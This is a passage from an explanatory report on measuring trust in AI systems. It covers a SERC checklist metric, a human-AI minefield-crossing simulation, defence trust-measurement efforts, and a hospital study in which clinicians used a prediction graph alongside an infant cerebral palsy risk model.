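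Each answer leads to a recommendation. If a programme has defined the limits of its hardware, testers should test up to those limits. Otherwise, they should test the hardware until it fails. For the item on replacing the model, a "yes" means an AI expert examines the documented procedure, and a "no" means testers ask for a live demonstration.

Pomales and Charnetzki describe the metric as quantitative, but SERC reports that it produces recommendations instead of a single score. Recommendations are probably the better choice, because if each item counted equally, a programme that ignored explainability could still score 13 out of 14, or 93%. The explainability item is also easy to satisfy on paper. To evaluate the explanations, testers would need measures of faithfulness and understanding, which the checklist leaves out.

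In September 2025, Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for partners to validate the recommendations in pilot projects. They presented no results from a real programme, so there is no evidence yet that systems with better checklist results are more trustworthy.

### Trust between people and machines in defence research

SERC's report includes results from a simulation of people and AI working together. Aditya Singh of George Washington University used a US Army scenario to compare several ways for an unmanned vehicle to cross a minefield. In some, either a person or the AI had full control, and in others they shared the decisions. The measures included crossing time and the number of explosive devices the vehicle hit.

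The mixed teams often had unpredictable trade-offs, which depended heavily on how complex the surroundings were and how well the trust between person and AI was calibrated. Their results did not simply fall between the person's and the AI's, so a tester could not have worked them out by testing each separately. These findings come from a simulation and may not hold with real crews.

SERC and the US Army have also run the Trusted AI Challenge, a competition for student teams. A competition can produce new ideas for measuring trust, but those ideas would still need validation on a system in regular use.

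The Software Engineering Institute set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation with the Department of Defense in 2023. The centre's longer-term research aim is to develop ways of measuring whether operators' trust matches what a system can do, so its existence does not prove that a validated measure is available.

Much of this work is still at the definition stage, as another contribution to SERC's workshop shows. American policy requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Elizabeth Mezzacappa of the Army's Armaments Center reviewed the literature on how to test for this. It is difficult to turn "appropriate" into requirements that a tester can measure. Mezzacappa recommends measuring mission success together with the operator's situational awareness, fatigue, workload and trust,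 which is again a profile.

### Nine infants and a prediction graph

The most detailed account of explanations in practice is *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026), which followed a development team at a hospital in Norway for 18 months. The team's model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a disorder that affects movement, from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried the system on nine infants. They saw each prediction only after deciding on further treatment, to limit its effect on the infants' care.

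Sporsem and colleagues collected observations and interviews, including 73 hours of observing the clinicians. They report no trust questionnaire and no rate of reliance.

The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they wanted, but the clinicians could not say. The team then showed them predictions with no explanation and waited for questions. The clinicians asked none about the first infant, because everyone agreed that the risk was low. The model estimated a 1% risk for the second infant, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked to see what the model had detected in the video.

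The developers also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a ten-second clip until they all saw the same signs. The developers then built a graph of the model's estimate for each five-second window, so that clinicians could find the part of the video with the highest estimate and judge it for themselves. The team had expected to need methods such as SHAP and GradCAM, but found this simple graph more useful to the clinicians.

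The only serious disagreement was over the eighth infant. The model estimated a risk of 76%, well above its threshold of 35%, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. After looking at the graph, one clinician watched the video again and did another assessment, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the infant more closely.

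Sporsem and colleagues conclude that experts need to be able to compare a system's output with their own assessment, and they call this kind of requirement an "evaluative requirement". The observations support this as an account of what these three clinicians wanted, but they do not show that the graph improved decisions. Sporsem and colleagues do not report whether the eighth infant turned out to have cerebral palsy, which clinicians can usually diagnose with confidence only when a child is one to two years old. About one in ten infants in the screening programme has the condition, so the expected number of cases in a group of nine is only about one.

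The graph also allows the mistake that the inspectors could make with blade 47. It shows when the model's estimate was high, but not what in the video made it high. For the third infant, two clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds, saw a clenched fist, and compared it with what the model had detected. Nobody tested whether the fist had affected the estimate. Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians may come to believe the system reasons as they do, and then give its output too much weight.

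Two of the paper's authors were also participants in the study, but they did not collect or analyse the data. The hospital, the university and one author may benefit financially if the system goes on sale.

A larger study could measure more of the profile with few changes. The clinicians already made a judgement before seeing the model's, so recording a second one afterwards would show how often they followed good and bad advice. That would require many disagreements, not just one, and a wait of a year or two for the diagnoses. The developers could test the clinicians' idea about the fist much sooner by editing the fist out of the video and running the model again.
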